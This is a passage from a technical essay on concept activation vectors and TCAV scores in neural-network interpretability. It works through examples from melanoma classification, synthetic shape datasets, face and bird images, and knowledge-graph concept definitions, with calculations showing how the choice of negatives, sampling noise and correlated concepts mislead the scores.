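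| What raises the melanoma output | Regular, against no vessels | Irregular, against no vessels | Regular, against mixed vessels | Irregular, against mixed vessels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vessels and irregularity | +0.63 | +1.26 | −1 | +1 |
| Vessels only | +0.95 | +0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Vessels and regularity | +1.26 | +0.63 | +1 | −1 |

When the negative images are lesions without vessels, all the derivatives are positive, so "irregular vessels" gets a TCAV score of 1 for every network, including the one that learned the reverse of the clinical rule. A user who checked only this concept would be satisfied with all three networks. The score for "regular vessels" is also 1, which would be a warning. With mixed negatives, the score for "irregular vessels" is 1 for the network that learned the clinical rule and 0 for the other two.

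As with the invented horse detector, a significance test wouldn't reveal the problem, because the presence of vessels is a real property of the pictures and a network that responds to it will give a result that differs from the random baseline. Agreement across layers wouldn't help much either if every layer responds more strongly to the presence of vessels than to their regularity.

The verdict on the "absent" vectors may be slightly too harsh if it rests on the similarities. In the invented example, (3, 1) is a good representation of regular vessels as opposed to none. The label is incomplete, but a user who knew the contrast could still interpret the score. However, the classifiers are at most 75 per cent accurate, which is a reason to doubt even this limited interpretation.

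The derm7pt labels would allow a more direct approach, using lesions with irregular vessels as the negative set for regular ones. Kim and colleagues used this kind of relative CAV for stripes. With this negative set, the difference of means is (3, 1) − (3, −1) = (0, 2), and lesions without vessels are not used in the calculation. The accuracy of the CAV's classifier would also show whether the layer can distinguish regular from irregular vessels, which neither of the other two negative sets tests.

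The confounders have the reverse problem, since their vectors are better but their scores are less conclusive. To see where in the picture each vector depends on, Nicolson and colleagues computed the length of its entries at each location. The medical concepts were strongest in the centre, where the dataset places the lesion. This is reassuring, but regular and irregular vessels both appear there, so location can't show whether a vector distinguishes them. "Dark corners" was strongest in the corners, at least in the earlier layers. "Dark borders" was strong only along the top, which suggested that its 70 pictures didn't represent all the borders evenly.

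Nicolson and colleagues therefore randomly flipped the probe pictures horizontally and vertically. The vectors for all three confounders became more accurate and more of the scores became significant, although the "dark borders" vector remained lopsided. There was weak evidence that the network is sensitive to dark corners. However, the ruler appeared to raise the melanoma output in one layer and lower it in a later one, and the accuracies in these layers differed by less than one percentage point. So although everyone agrees on what a ruler is, the experiment doesn't settle whether rulers influence the diagnosis.

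### Chance and definition

A new batch of "absent" pictures also gives a somewhat different vector, but this is a different kind of change from replacing "absent" pictures with random ones. In their paper on α-TCAV, Schnoor and colleagues give formulas for the difference of means that separate the two. With n positive pictures, N negative ones, and covariance matrices Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ for the two kinds,

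average of v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

covariance of v = Σ⁺/n + Σ⁻/N

Different batches from the same pool give results that scatter around the same average, and the scatter shrinks as the batches grow. Choosing another pool changes μ⁻ and therefore the average itself. In the vessel example, even a million lesions without vessels would give a very precise estimate of (3, 1), not (0, 1).

Wenkmann and Garreau prove a similar result for vectors from logistic regression in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. They keep the positive examples fixed and let the number N of random examples grow. They measure variability by the sum of the variances of the vector's entries, which falls in proportion to 1/N. The proof assumes that the vector converges as N grows, an assumption they check empirically.

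They tested this on images, tables, text and combinations of images and text, with N between 10 and 300. To each set of results they fitted a curve of the form a/N + b, where b is the variance that would remain however many random examples were added. These are the values of the fitted curves for texture concepts such as "striped" in one layer of a ResNet-50:

| Fitting method | Variance at N = 10 | Variance at N = 300 |
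|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.035 |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.79 | 0.50 |

A pure 1/N law would reduce the variance by a factor of 30. The difference of means comes fairly close, reducing it by a factor of 21, but the support vector machine reduces it by a factor of only 1.6. This matters because Wenkmann and Garreau describe the support vector machine as the default classifier in the original TCAV software. One possible reason for the small reduction is that training this classifier also involves random steps, whose effect may not shrink as pictures are added.

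The theorem also doesn't account for random variation in the choice of positive images. In the covariance formula, the term Σ⁺/n stays the same however many negatives the user adds. If a user replaced 70 pictures of irregular vessels with another 70 from a different hospital, the vector might change considerably, and neither repeated runs nor thousands of extra negatives would reveal this.

Sampling noise may explain why the real vessel vectors had a similarity of 0.11 and not something like 0.8. Nicolson and colleagues use all the activations of a layer, which in the last block of a ResNet50 means roughly 100,000. Suppose that each activation has a variance of 1 and that the true differences of means for the two kinds of vessels both have a squared length of 490. With 70 positives and 70 negatives, noise adds about 100,000 × (1/70 + 1/70) = 2,857 to the squared length of each vector. If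 the true similarity is 0.8 and the vectors come from separate batches, the measured similarity will be about

0.8 × 490 / (490 + 2,857) = 0.12

A similar figure can arise when the concepts are unrelated. Suppose the true differences are perpendicular, but both concepts draw their negatives from the same pool of 280 "absent" pictures. Two batches of 70 then share a quarter of their pictures on average. The shared pictures shift both vectors in the same direction, which adds 100,000/280 = 357 to their dot product and gives a similarity of 357/3,347 = 0.11.

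For other datasets, Nicolson and colleagues compare only vectors with different negative batches, which avoids this effect when the pool is large. But 30 separate batches of 70 would take 2,100 "absent" pictures, so with derm7pt the batches may well overlap. They could test whether shared pictures cause the similarity by using half of the "absent" pictures for regular vessels and the other half for irregular ones. This would remove any similarity due to shared pictures and leave any due to the vessels.

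### Scores that don't settle

Wenkmann and Garreau found that in most of their settings the TCAV score did not become stable even when the vector did. The variance of the score fell at first and then levelled off while the vector continued to improve.

They attribute this to inputs near a decision boundary. The boundary in question lies between positive and negative sensitivity to the concept, so a lesion can be close to it even if the network is certain of the diagnosis. For one input, let μ be the true sensitivity and σ²/N the variance that the sampling of examples causes. If the estimated sensitivity is normally distributed, it comes out positive with probability

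Φ(√N μ/σ)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. For μ/σ = 0.1, this probability is 0.69 with 25 examples, 0.84 with 100 and 0.98 with 400. But for μ = 0 it is always 0.5.

Averaging over many inputs doesn't remove the problem, because the sensitivity of every input is computed with the same vector. Suppose 60 per cent of the melanoma pictures have a clearly positive sensitivity, 20 per cent have a clearly negative one, and the other 20 per cent are borderline with similar gradients. Then the borderline sensitivities change sign together, and the score is 0.6 in some runs and 0.8 in others.

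Wenkmann and Garreau offer this explanation of the plateau as an intuition. A sensitivity of exactly zero must be rare in a real network, and a small one will get a stable sign with enough examples. The apparent plateau between 10 and 300 examples may therefore be a very slow decline.

The importance of the plateau varies widely. In the ResNet-50 layer above, with logistic regression, the fitted variance of the score levels off at 0.0013, a standard deviation of 0.04, which hardly matters. For concepts about adjectives in a language model that classifies film reviews, it levels off at 0.023 in one layer, a standard deviation of 0.15. In a small network that predicts income, the score for the concept "female" with a support vector machine has a standard deviation of 0.27, so the concept's influence could easily appear positive in one run and negative in the next.

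Their advice depends on what the user needs. For a stable vector, they recommend the difference of means with as many random examples as possible. For a stable score, they recommend dividing the examples into s batches, fitting a vector to each and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average falls as 1/s. They tested this by dividing 2,000 random examples into different numbers of batches.

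Schnoor and colleagues object that smaller batches also make each vector noisier. With a budget of 400 examples, we can use their formulas to compare a single vector with the average over five batches of 80 for one input. If the input is neutral, the score has a variance of 0.25 with the single vector and 0.05 with the five batches. If μ/σ = 0.1, however, the single vector gives an average score of 0.98 with a variance of 0.022, whereas the five batches give an average of 0.81 with a variance of 0.030. Splitting the budget helps with borderline inputs, but for clearer ones it can pull the score towards one half and make it less stable.

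### What a graded score can repair

α-TCAV, with its graded value in place of each input's sign, keeps all the examples together for one vector. For m inputs with sensitivities S₁, …, Sₘ, the score is

(1/m) Σᵢ Φ(κSᵢ/τᵢ)

where τᵢ is the standard deviation of Sᵢ that results from the sampling of the examples, and κ determines how steep the transition from 0 to 1 is. To estimate τᵢ, one combines the covariance of the vector with the gradient for that input:

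τᵢ² = ∇h(a(xᵢ))ᵀ Cov(v) ∇h(a(xᵢ))

When κ = 1, an input whose sensitivity is three standard deviations above zero contributes 0.999, almost the same as the 1 it contributes in ordinary TCAV. An input whose sensitivity is only half a standard deviation above zero contributes 0.69. As κ grows, the score approaches the ordinary TCAV score, and as κ approaches 0, every input's contribution approaches one half.

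Schnoor and colleagues recommend two values of κ for different purposes. With κ = 1, each contribution is the probability that the input's true sensitivity is positive, if the noise is normal and all values of the sensitivity were equally plausible beforehand. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the expected score is the same as for an average over s batches, and the variance is no larger, and roughly a third smaller for a neutral input.

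With either choice, a neutral input's contribution still varies randomly. With κ = 1, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12, compared with 1/4 for the ordinary vote. This reduction is worthwhile, but adding more examples doesn't lower the variance further, because τᵢ shrinks along with the random fluctuations in Sᵢ.

The graded score doesn't measure the strength of an influence either. With κ = 1 and enough examples, it approaches 1 whenever the sensitivity is consistently positive, whether tiny or large. A user who wants to know how much irregular vessels matter to the diagnosis would have to look at the derivatives.

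It also can't correct a poorly chosen contrast, as an experiment by Schnoor and colleagues with bird photographs shows. They fitted 250 vectors for each combination of ten attributes and ten classes of birds, with budgets of 40, 160 and 400 examples, and compared the scores with two reference directions. The pooled reference is the difference between all birds with an attribute and all birds without it. Since some species have the attribute far more often than others, this difference partly reflects the mixture of species. The balanced reference avoids much of this by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species and averaging over the species. This limits the influence of species in roughly the way the mixed negative set limits the influence of vessels.

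The version of α-TCAV designed to match the average over batches had the lowest variance of the methods Schnoor and colleagues compared. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed, so a user who only wants to know which concepts score highest gains little. With larger budgets, the error against the balanced reference rose slightly for some of the graded scores. Schnoor and colleagues explain that as the noise shrinks, the systematic gap between the pooled direction and the balanced one becomes more visible. The same would happen with the network that responds to vessels and ignores their regularity, whose α-TCAV score for "irregular vessels" with κ = 1 would approach 1 as the user added lesions without vessels to the negative set.

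## Red triangles: concepts that occur together in the data

Nobody knows exactly what the melanoma network learned, so it is hard to prove that any of its TCAV scores is wrong. Nicolson and colleagues therefore also ran experiments in which they could compare the scores with a known rule. They wrote a program to generate Elements, a dataset of images of simple objects. In its simplest version, each image contains four objects. Each object is a square, circle, triangle or plus sign. It is red, green or blue, and solid, spotted or striped.

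The 69 classes are the combinations of two or three of these properties, such as "striped triangles" or "solid red squares". An image belongs to every class that matches at least one of its objects. The label "striped triangles" depends on texture and shape but not on colour, so a high TCAV score for "red" would need an explanation. No such rule defines which photographs show zebras. The program generates an image in 0.004 seconds, so it can produce whatever training or probe images an experiment requires.

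### From independent to inseparable

Nicolson and colleagues trained the same kind of network on three versions of the data, which differ only in how red and triangles are related. In the version we call independent, all combinations are equally likely. In the one-way version, only triangles may be red, but triangles may also be green or blue. In the inseparable version, every red object is a triangle and every triangle is red.

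For each network, they fitted several "red" and "triangle" vectors with different random negatives and averaged the cosine similarities. The two concepts showed no positive association in the independent version and a small one in the one-way version. In the inseparable version, a "red" vector was nearly as similar to a "triangle" vector as to another "red" vector.

They attribute the trend to the growing association between red and triangles in the data. This can affect the vectors because the network may learn to represent the two together, or because the probe images may mix them. A positive image for "red" contains four red objects whose shapes and textures occur with red in the dataset, so in the one-way version all four are triangles.

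The probe images alone could produce the whole trend. Suppose a layer has two activations, the share of objects that are red and the share that are triangles, so that it keeps the two concepts completely apart. Suppose also that all permitted pairs of colour and shape are equally common. The differences of means are then:

| Version | Average random image | "Red" vector | "Triangle" vector | Cosine similarity |
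|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | (1/3, 1/4) | (2/3, 0) | (0, 3/4) | 0 |
| One-way | (1/9, 1/3) | (8/9, 2/3) | (2/9, 2/3) | 0.82 |
| Inseparable | (1/7, 1/7) | (6/7, 6/7) | (6/7, 6/7) | 1 |

One could find out how much the real networks contribute by fitting the vectors for all three with the same probe images, including red circles and red squares.

The examples can also explain why the vectors for different colours have negative similarities. An image with four red objects contains no blue ones, whereas a random image usually does. If a layer has three activations, each equal to the share of objects that have one of three colours, the differences of means for "red" and "blue" are (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3), and their similarity is −0.5. With six colours it would be −0.2, and the negative similarities were weaker in a version of Elements with six colours. Nicolson and colleagues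 suggest instead that the network has learned that a red object can't be blue, so "red" also means "not blue and not green".

Nicolson and colleagues call a vector entangled with a second concept if every positive example of the second concept projects further along the vector than every negative example. Real examples rarely separate so cleanly, so the researchers compare the distributions of the projections. Triangles projected about as far as random images along the "red" vector from the independent version, and further along the "red" vectors from the other two versions.

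Similar overlaps occur in photographs. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, "hedge" was among the concepts most similar to "sidewalk", and many of the pictures used to define "hedge" showed a hedge beside a path or road.

### Does the network use red?

For the class "striped triangles", only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores in several layers of the network trained on the independent version. With the one-way version, "red" also scored high. Nicolson and colleagues consider this score misleading. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, out of 5,000 in total, so they think it is unlikely to use red.

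The accuracy rules out a network that recognizes triangles only when they are red. Such a network would miss green and blue striped triangles, which must be the only striped triangles in many of the 2,374 images. But a network could still treat red as additional evidence for a triangle. In the one-way version, this never leads to a mistake because every red object is a triangle.

Two hypothetical networks, A and B, classify an object as a striped triangle when their output exceeds 0.5. For a striped object, network A outputs 1 if the object is a triangle and 0 otherwise. Network B does the same but adds 0.6 if the object is red.

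| Striped object | Occurs in the one-way version | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Blue triangle | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Red triangle | Yes | 1 | 1.6 |
| Red circle | No | 0 | 0.6 |

Both networks correctly classify every object that can occur in this version, so accuracy on its test images can't distinguish them. Nicolson and colleagues argue that a network can't be accurate on Elements without representing the concepts separately, because every combination has its own class. The one-way version weakens that argument, since it contains no red circles and no class for them. The shortcut may also be easier to learn, because colours are easy to read from the activations in every layer, while shapes are harder to read in an early layer.

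Still, their explanation of the high score is plausible. If the output rises only with triangles, as in network A, a "red" vector needs to overlap only slightly with the triangle direction to get a high score. Even a cosine similarity of 0.1 makes the derivative positive for every image, so the TCAV score is 1. Network B would also get a score of 1. The high score is therefore poor evidence that the network uses red, which justifies their warning, but the network might still use red.

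A simple test would be to recolour a blue striped triangle red and see whether the output rises. The one-way version allows both images, so neither would be unlike the training data. The test would identify network B, whose output rises from 1 to 1.6, but would miss a network that accepts either red or a triangle and gives no higher output when both are present. A striped red circle would identify both networks, although the response to an object absent from the training data might be erratic.

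### Stripes on the left, stripes in a later layer

A concept vector can also depend on something the user never thought of as part of the concept, such as position. Many layers of a convolutional network keep a grid of locations, each with its own activations, so a concept vector has separate entries for the left and right of the image. When Nicolson and colleagues placed striped objects only on the left of the positive images, the vector's entries for the right were close to zero. The vector therefore represents stripes on the left, even though "striped" correctly describes every positive image.

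To see whether this affects the scores, they trained a network on classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, "stripes" and "stripes on the left" had high TCAV scores, while "stripes on the right" often did no better than random vectors. Someone whose examples happened to show stripes only on the right could conclude that stripes don't matter. With ImageNet photographs, they greyed out either the middle or the edges of the probe images. For some classes, a concept scored above the random baseline with one set of images and below it with the other.

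A concept vector can also depend on position by chance. Each "striped" vector in the ResNet-50 was stronger in some places than in others, and which places depended on the random negative examples. These differences evened out only when Nicolson and colleagues averaged over many vectors.

The layer matters because "striped" needn't have the same effect everywhere in the network. Let f be the part of the network that turns the activations a of one layer into those of a later layer. Vectors v₁ and v₂ in the two layers have the same effect if, for every input,

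f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

Nicolson and colleagues prove that this is possible only if f is the sum of a linear function and one that repeats with period v₁. This condition is restrictive because it rules out a common operation in neural networks, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the result by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 leaves the result at 0, so no single v₂ can match both changes.

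This condition is so strict that failing it is weak evidence that the meaning has changed. Their measurements are more informative. For "striped" in the ResNet-50, ordinary vectors from two layers had more similar effects than random vectors did, but less similar than the best vector they could find by optimization. They also generated images that project strongly onto the "car" vectors, which contained box-like shapes for earlier layers and recognizable parts of cars for later ones.

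The direction of a concept's influence can also change from layer to layer, as it did for the ruler in the melanoma network. In Elements, "cross" appeared to raise the output for "solid red squares" in one layer and lower it in the next, although the classifiers recognized shapes with over 93 per cent accuracy in both. A cross is not evidence for a red square, so at least the positive result is misleading.

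To measure how often layers disagree, Nicolson and colleagues take the share p of layers in which a concept's TCAV score is above the average for random vectors, and compute

layer consistency = |2p − 1|

The result is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the influence and 0 if they are evenly divided. These are the averages over many pairings of a concept with a class:

| | Elements | ImageNet |
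|---|---|---|
| Pairings | 690 | 96 |
| Average consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Consistency of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |
| Consistency of 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

If a pairing has consistency C, the majority contains a share (1 + C)/2 of its layers. On average, a layer picked at random therefore agrees with the majority about 92 per cent of the time in Elements and 93 per cent in ImageNet. This is fairly reassuring for a user who can test only one layer, but in some pairings a quarter or more of the layers disagree with the majority. The majority can also be wrong if the same entanglement affects every layer.

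### Balancing the examples

The most direct way to separate red from triangles is to change the probe images. If the positives are red objects of all four shapes and the negatives are green and blue objects of all four shapes, the difference of means in the invented layer is (1, 0), regardless of the training data. A real network may still represent red and triangles together, in which case their vectors will remain similar because of the network rather than the probe images.

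The bird experiment by Schnoor and colleagues shows that balancing matters with real photographs. For some pairs of attribute and class, the share of images with a positive sensitivity differed considerably depending on whether the direction was computed with the species balanced or pooled.

The drawback is that someone has to find or make the unusual pictures. Red circles are easy to draw, but photographs of hedges far from any path are harder to get, and some combinations may not exist. The user must also know which properties to balance, and ten yes-or-no properties already give 1,024 combinations. If a combination never appeared in training, the network's activations for it may be unlike those for ordinary red objects.

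### Subtracting the means

Pahde and colleagues recommend the difference of means, which they call a pattern-based CAV, because a classifier's direction depends on variation unrelated to the concept. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) makes the same point about linear models in general and calls this variation a distractor.

Suppose stripes raise only the first of two activations, while bright light raises both equally, in striped and plain pictures alike. A classifier can cancel out the light by subtracting the second activation from the first, which gives the direction (1, −1). But adding stripes moves the activations along (1, 0), which is the direction the difference of means finds. If the network's output rises with the second activation and doesn't depend on the first, adding stripes doesn't change the output, yet the derivative along the classifier's direction is negative.

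Pahde and colleagues tested this with their synthetic birds. An accurate network had to use the body part that defined the class, so the TCAV score should be far from 0.5. In two of the three networks, the difference of means reached the largest possible distance from 0.5 and the classifiers' vectors did not. In the third, all methods reached it. The measure is somewhat lenient because a score of 0 rates as highly as a score of 1.

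For concepts that occur together, however, subtracting the means can be worse than training a classifier. In the invented layer for the one-way version, it gave "red" and "triangle" a similarity of 0.82. The covariance matrix of the random images is proportional to

Σ = [8 6; 6 18]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying Σ by (1, 0) gives (8, 6), which is proportional to the difference of means for "red". The classifier's direction Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻) is therefore (1, 0). In the same way, the direction for "triangle" is (0, 1), so the classifier separates the concepts perfectly. It can do so because the random images include green and blue triangles, which show how shape varies when colour doesn't. In the inseparable version there are none, and neither method can help.

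Real classifiers are trained on limited data with a penalty on large weights, so they correct for such correlations only partly. This may be why the linear classifiers of Nicolson and colleagues left a small similarity in the one-way version. The difference of means doesn't correct for the correlations at all. This weakness couldn't show up in the bird pictures, because the birds' parts varied independently, and Pahde and colleagues leave correlated concepts to future work. The difference of means is also worse at detecting concepts, so Pahde and colleagues suggest a classifier for users who mainly want to know whether a picture contains the concept.

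### Pushing the vectors apart

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, take up this problem. They leave the network unchanged and fit the vectors for all concepts together. To the usual loss L, which in their experiments is the one that leads to the difference of means, they add a penalty for similarity:

L + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

The rows of C are the concept vectors, scaled to length 1, so CCᵀ contains their cosine similarities. I is again the identity matrix, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. For two concepts, the penalty is 2α times the square of their cosine similarity, so it is zero only if the vectors are perpendicular. α determines how much the penalty counts compared with fitting the examples.

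They tested the method on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes, and on synthetic birds for which they had paired each type of beak with a particular tail 70 per cent of the time. After 300 rounds of training, the vectors were almost or completely perpendicular, and the average AUC had fallen only slightly. The effect varied by concept. On one network, the "pale skin" vector became a better detector, while the "young" vector deteriorated the most. In a separate test, values of α between 0.0001 and 1 worked well, but much larger values reduced AUC drastically.

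AUC doesn't measure what else a vector responds to, so Erogullari and colleagues also used the vectors to edit images. When they added the ordinary "necktie" vector to faces in an image generator, some faces gained moustaches or glasses as well as a tie. The separated vector added the tie with much less unwanted change of this kind, though they show this only through examples.

Their stronger test used artificial marks. They put a timestamp on 40 per cent of the photographs of blond people and 0.5 per cent of the others. They also added a white box to half of the photographs with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. A network trained to recognize blond hair learned to rely on the timestamp. When they removed the ordinary "timestamp" vector from the activations, the network relied on the timestamp slightly less, but its accuracy on photographs without artificial marks fell substantially.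 When they removed the separated vector instead, the network did well both on these photographs and on a set in which every photograph had a timestamp.

This is good evidence that separation can help, but perpendicular vectors can still be wrong. In the invented layer for the one-way version, the vectors scaled to length 1 are (0.80, 0.60) for "red" and (0.32, 0.95) for "triangle". Rotating them apart by equal angles until they are perpendicular gives (0.99, 0.16) and (−0.16, 0.99). For an output that depends only on triangles, the derivative along "red" falls from 0.60 to 0.16 but stays positive, so the TCAV score for "red" remains 1.

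In the inseparable version, both concepts have the same positive images. The penalty still favours two perpendicular vectors, but the examples don't determine which one should be called "red". Even with ideal examples, perpendicular vectors may be the wrong target. Beards and moustaches, for instance, are both facial hair, so the network may properly represent them in similar directions.

### When red triangles belong together

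Separating the vectors makes sense for a user who wants to know which of two properties affects the output, but other users mean the combination. In much of Europe, a triangle with a red border is a warning sign, so someone who asks whether a driving model responds to warning signs is asking about red and triangles together. Nicolson and colleagues think we shouldn't treat blue and the sky as independent either. A "sky" vector without blue might represent little more than overcast weather, and a low TCAV score for it wouldn't mean that the network ignores the sky.

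A person looking for shortcuts may also want to examine the correlated vectors before pushing them apart, since separating them would hide the correlation. If "necktie" overlaps with "moustache", the overlap is a reason to check how often the two appear together in the photographs and whether the network relies on the combination.

Erogullari and colleagues allow for such differences by giving each pair of concepts its own weight in the penalty. A weight above 1 separates the pair more strictly, and a weight below 1 leaves more of the overlap. The user could separate "timestamp" from "box" but let "beard" and "moustache" remain similar.

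For a network trained on the inseparable version of the data, "red triangle" is the most specific label that the data can justify. That label is enough for a user who wants to predict the network's answers, as long as the network only ever sees such objects. If it might also be given red circles, the user will have to test it on some to find out how it responds.

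## Sport, fruit and motor vehicle: letting the user choose how broad a concept is

Only the user can say whether an explanation should treat red triangles as one concept or two. Tětková and colleagues argue that a concept's definition and examples should match what the user intends. They built a procedure that lets the user choose a word's meaning and breadth without assembling a dataset by hand.

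The procedure relies on knowledge graphs, which are databases of things and the relations between them. In Wikidata, the graph connected to Wikipedia, each entry has its own identifier, so the fruit apple is Q89 and the company Apple is Q312. Relations such as "subclass of" link narrower entries to broader ones. The WordNet database arranges the meanings of words in a similar hierarchy.

### From "house" to a set of pictures

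A user who types "house" first chooses which meaning of the word they intend, such as the building rather than the dance music, and then sees example pictures. If the pictures aren't what they had in mind, they can switch to the broader "building" or the narrower "cottage" and look again. They can also add sub-concepts and confirm the meaning of each, for instance to make sure that the examples include tree houses.

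The program does the rest automatically. For images, it searches Wikimedia Commons, a free media archive, for pictures whose records state that they depict the chosen item or one of its instances or subclasses, and draws a random sample. For text, it takes sentences of 50 to 500 characters from the item's Wikipedia article and adds sentences from articles on its subclasses if there are too few. The negatives are random pictures of unrelated things, or random sentences from a pool of more than 25,000 articles.

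This yields far more examples than most labelled datasets contain. For "cat", Wikimedia has 31,158 pictures and Pascal has 1,080. Users can choose from about 23,000 Wikidata entries that count as classes, but they can't choose a concept that nobody has entered. For specialized fields such as medicine, Tětková and colleagues suggest specialized graphs. They prefer graphs to asking a language model for a list of concepts because they consider the answers of models such as GPT-3 unreliable and hard to reproduce. Wikidata also changes as volunteers edit it, so a user who wants a repeatable explanation should keep the list of pictures as well as the identifier.

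### How a broad concept averages its parts

Moving from "cycling" up to "sport" changes the vector in a way we can calculate. Suppose a share pₖ of the sport pictures show sub-concept k, each picture shows only one sport, and vₖ is the difference of means for sub-concept k. If all the vectors use the same negatives, the difference of means for "sport" is

v = Σₖ pₖvₖ

Before we scale the vectors to length 1, the directional derivative for "sport" is the same weighted average of the derivatives for the individual sports. Suppose the derivative of some output is +3 for cycling and −1 for swimming. If a quarter of the pictures show cycling and the rest show swimming, the derivative for "sport" is 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0. If half show cycling, it is +1. The user chose the same entry in both cases, but the explanation depends on how many pictures of each sport people uploaded.

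The real collections are very uneven. Tětková and colleagues found 22,558 pictures for "sport", at most 450 of them of cycling and at most 183 of gymnastics. They found 1,818 pictures for "fruit" and 1,431 for "apple". If Wikidata places all the apple pictures under fruit, nearly four fifths of the fruit pictures show apples. That may suit a user who wants fruit as it appears in the archive, but one who considers apples, bananas and berries equally part of the category should draw the same number of pictures from each.

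It isn't clear that Wikidata places them there, because the hierarchy and the pictures come from different graphs. Tětková and colleagues took the sub-concepts from WordNet and matched them to Wikidata entries. They kept 39 kinds of fruit with at least 50 pictures each. Given the figures for apples and berries, the 39 kinds have at least 3,473 pictures in total, almost twice as many as "fruit" itself. So either many pictures belong to several kinds of fruit, or the search for "fruit" misses some of the fruits in WordNet.

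Moving down the hierarchy causes a different problem. When the user replaces "building" with "cottage", the positive examples become more specific, but the negatives are still random pictures of unrelated things. These differ from cottages mainly in not showing a building, so the "cottage" vector may represent little more than the presence of a building, just as vectors for regular and irregular vessels can both represent the presence of vessels. The graph could help because it also lists neighbouring concepts, such as detached houses and tree houses. With those as negatives, the vector would have to capture what distinguishes cottages from them.

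### Regions instead of directions

The examples of a broad concept may also be too scattered for any single direction to represent. Suppose one activation averages 3 for cycling, −3 for gymnastics and 0 for pictures without sport. If the two sports are equally common, the difference between the means for pictures with and without sport is 0, and no threshold on this activation separates the two groups.

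Tětková and colleagues therefore also test concept activation regions (CARs), which drop the requirement of a flat boundary. They fit a support vector classifier with a radial kernel, which compares a new input with the examples by distance. With activations a for the new input and aᵢ for example i, the classifier computes

f(a) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖a − aᵢ‖²) + b

where yᵢ is 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. Training determines the weights αᵢ, which are never negative, and the constant b, while γ controls how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. The region consists of all points where f(a) is positive. In the invented layer, it could have one part around 3 and another around −3, so that both sports fall inside and the other pictures fall outside.

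A region has no single direction, so to find out how the output responds to "more sport", the user would have to say whether that means a step towards cycling or towards gymnastics. A simpler measure is the share of a class's inputs that fall inside the region, but this shows how closely the class resembles the concept in that layer, not whether the output depends on the concept.

Tětková and colleagues found that CARs and CAVs agreed on more than 80 per cent of their predictions in the later layers of data2vec, one of the image models they used, and take this as evidence that the choice between them matters little. But two classifiers that are each 85 per cent accurate and make independent mistakes would agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5 per cent of a balanced test set, and two that are 90 per cent accurate would agree on 82 per cent. Two classifiers can therefore agree on most predictions and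 still represent the concept quite differently.

### New negatives and new photographs

The experiments cover two image models, data2vec and ViT, and two language models, RoBERTa and BERT. Each comes in a pretrained version and a fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned image models were trained further to classify ImageNet photographs, and the fine-tuned language models to recognize emotions. Most vectors use 200 positive and 200 negative examples. Accuracy was low and unstable in some layers with only 30 or 50 examples, and highest with 1,000.

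To see how much the random negatives matter, Tětková and colleagues drew ten negative sets for each of the concepts "sport", "fruit" and "motor vehicle" and compared the resulting CAVs. The average cosine similarity ranged from 0.59 for "sport" in BERT to 0.86 for "motor vehicle" in RoBERTa. They call this high robustness. These similarities are far from chance, but 0.59 still corresponds to an angle of 54 degrees between two vectors for the same concept. All ten negative sets come from the same pool, so the test measures only sampling noise.

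Changing the source of the photographs had a larger effect. For each of "bicycle", "bottle", "cat", "potted plant" and "sheep", the researchers fitted one vector to Wikimedia pictures and another to Pascal pictures. In data2vec, the two vectors had a similarity of 0.15 to 0.35 in the pretrained version and 0.2 to 0.5 in the fine-tuned one, compared with 0.7 to 0.85 for vectors fitted with new negatives from the same source.

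They also tested each Wikimedia vector on the Pascal pictures, a check missing from the comparison of ADE20k with Pascal. In later layers, accuracy was 65 to 85 per cent for the pretrained version and 73 to 97 per cent for the fine-tuned one, compared with 80 to 90 per cent on Wikimedia pictures. Much of what the vectors detect in Wikimedia pictures is therefore also present in Pascal pictures, so the two sources do not define the word by entirely different sub-concepts.

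A short calculation shows how both results can hold. Suppose each vector has a cosine similarity of c with a direction that is useful in both datasets, and the rest of each vector is unrelated to the rest of the other. Their similarity with each other is then c². If the two kinds of pictures lie s standard deviations apart along the useful direction, and the activations vary equally in all directions, the accuracy of each vector is

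accuracy = Φ(cs/2)

For s = 4, the best possible accuracy is 98 per cent. Two vectors with a similarity of only 0.35 have c = 0.59 and reach 88 per cent on either dataset. Two vectors with a similarity of 0.2 still reach 81 per cent.

This is good news for a user who only wants to find cats. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to use "cat" to explain another output, because the derivative depends on the whole vector, including the parts that the two datasets don't share. The test also doesn't show how broad the concept is. The negatives came from unrelated classes, so a vector that responded to all furry animals could do well on it.

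### Why sport holds together less well

Tětková and colleagues then asked whether the models group concepts as people do. They fitted vectors for the sub-concepts of "sport", "fruit" and "motor vehicle", two levels deep in WordNet, and compared them in several ways. One test uses triplets of two sub-concepts from the same main concept and one from another, such as apple, orange and cycling. The model is correct if the two that belong together have the highest cosine similarity of any pair, which would happen a third of the time by chance.

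These are the results for the pretrained models, averaged over layers. Where a cell has three values, they are for sport, fruit and motor vehicle, in that order:

| Model | Similarity for one concept with new negatives | Similarity within a group | Similarity between groups | Right pair chosen in triplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (text) | 0.72 / 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.33 / 0.51 / 0.52 | 0.21 | 63% / 92% / 94% |
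| BERT (text) | 0.59 / 0.73 / 0.76 | 0.25 / 0.46 / 0.43 | 0.15 | 65% / 92% / 94% |
| data2vec (images) | 0.71 / 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.22 / 0.39 / 0.43 | 0.09 | 63% / 95% / 92% |
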